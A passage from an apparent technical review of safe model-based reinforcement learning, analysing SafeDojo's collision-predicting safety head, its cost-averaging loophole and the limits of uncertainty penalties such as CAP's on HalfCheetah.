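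A small network, the safety head, predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. It takes the current latent state and the proposed actions as inputs, so by default it does not use the video model's predictions for those steps. All the ablations used one task, in which the arm had to move a bowl to a plate. Safe success means completing the task without a collision.

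| Version | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60% | 48% |
| Without the safety head | – | 38% |
| Safety constraint removed | 40% | 34% |
| Future predictions added to the inputs | 58% | 50% |
| Future predictions as the only input | 52% | 36% |

Removing the safety head lowered safe success by ten points. This is the best evidence in this section that changing the cost estimate can affect safety while the dynamics model stays the same, but it is weak. The percentages suggest 50 trials per version, so the difference would be 24 safe successes against 19, which could easily be due to chance. The initial weight on safety had a larger effect. Safe success was 58% at a weight of 0.2, 48% at the 0.3 used in these ablations, and 26% at 0.6.

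Adding future predictions raised safe success by two percentage points, or one trial in 50. *SafeDojo* attributes the small gain to accumulated prediction errors that make the extra inputs noisy. If so, a more accurate video model might make them useful, but the experiment did not vary accuracy. The gain may also be small because the current state and proposed actions already contain most of the information needed to predict a collision within eight steps.

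*SafeDojo* also combines predicted costs in a way that can allow collisions. It averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in a trajectory and limits this average to 0.2. A trajectory with three steps where contact is certain and no risk at other steps scores 0.19 and passes. At the chosen settings, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, but the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of test episodes on this task.

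### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that they rely on an estimate of the model's prediction error, which can itself be wrong. A penalty protects the agent only where the estimated uncertainty is high enough. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that single networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and that disagreement within an ensemble is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. As with ensemble tubes, the networks can all share an error.

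*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that a pessimistic cost estimate keeps the expected cost within the budget if the model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated, meaning that the real dynamics lie within the estimated range. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the penalty with a requirement that the policy meet a tightened limit in every model sampled from a plausible set. This avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, but it also needs a calibrated model.

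CAP's penalty on HalfCheetah is vulnerable specifically because it uses the standard deviations that the networks predict. Zanger and colleagues warn that such predictions can become erratic away from the training data, and they changed the training loss to smooth them. Even when accurate, these standard deviations don't include the uncertainty due to missing data.

Feedback from real costs can correct a penalty that is too small on average, although some violations occur in the process. It can't correct a penalty that is too small only in a particular place, because CAP multiplies the uncertainty by the same κ everywhere. If the networks' predictions about one obstacle are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low, raising κ makes the agent more cautious elsewhere and hardly changes its behaviour near that obstacle. Only a better model or a better uncertainty estimate would help there.

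A more accurate model allows a smaller uncertainty penalty, just as it allows a smaller safety margin. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, and the penalty averages 0.02 per step. The penalty uses up 20 of the 25, leaving 5 for predicted cost. If a more accurate model halves the penalty, it leaves 15, and the agent can take shorter routes past hazards.

This gain may not appear in the violation count. CAP lowers κ whenever the real cost is below the limit, so it pushes the real cost up towards the limit whether the model is good or poor. On HalfCheetah, the final cost was 144, against a limit of 152. Giving CAP a more accurate model could therefore raise the return and leave the cost about the same, even if that model would have prevented violations under a fixed penalty.
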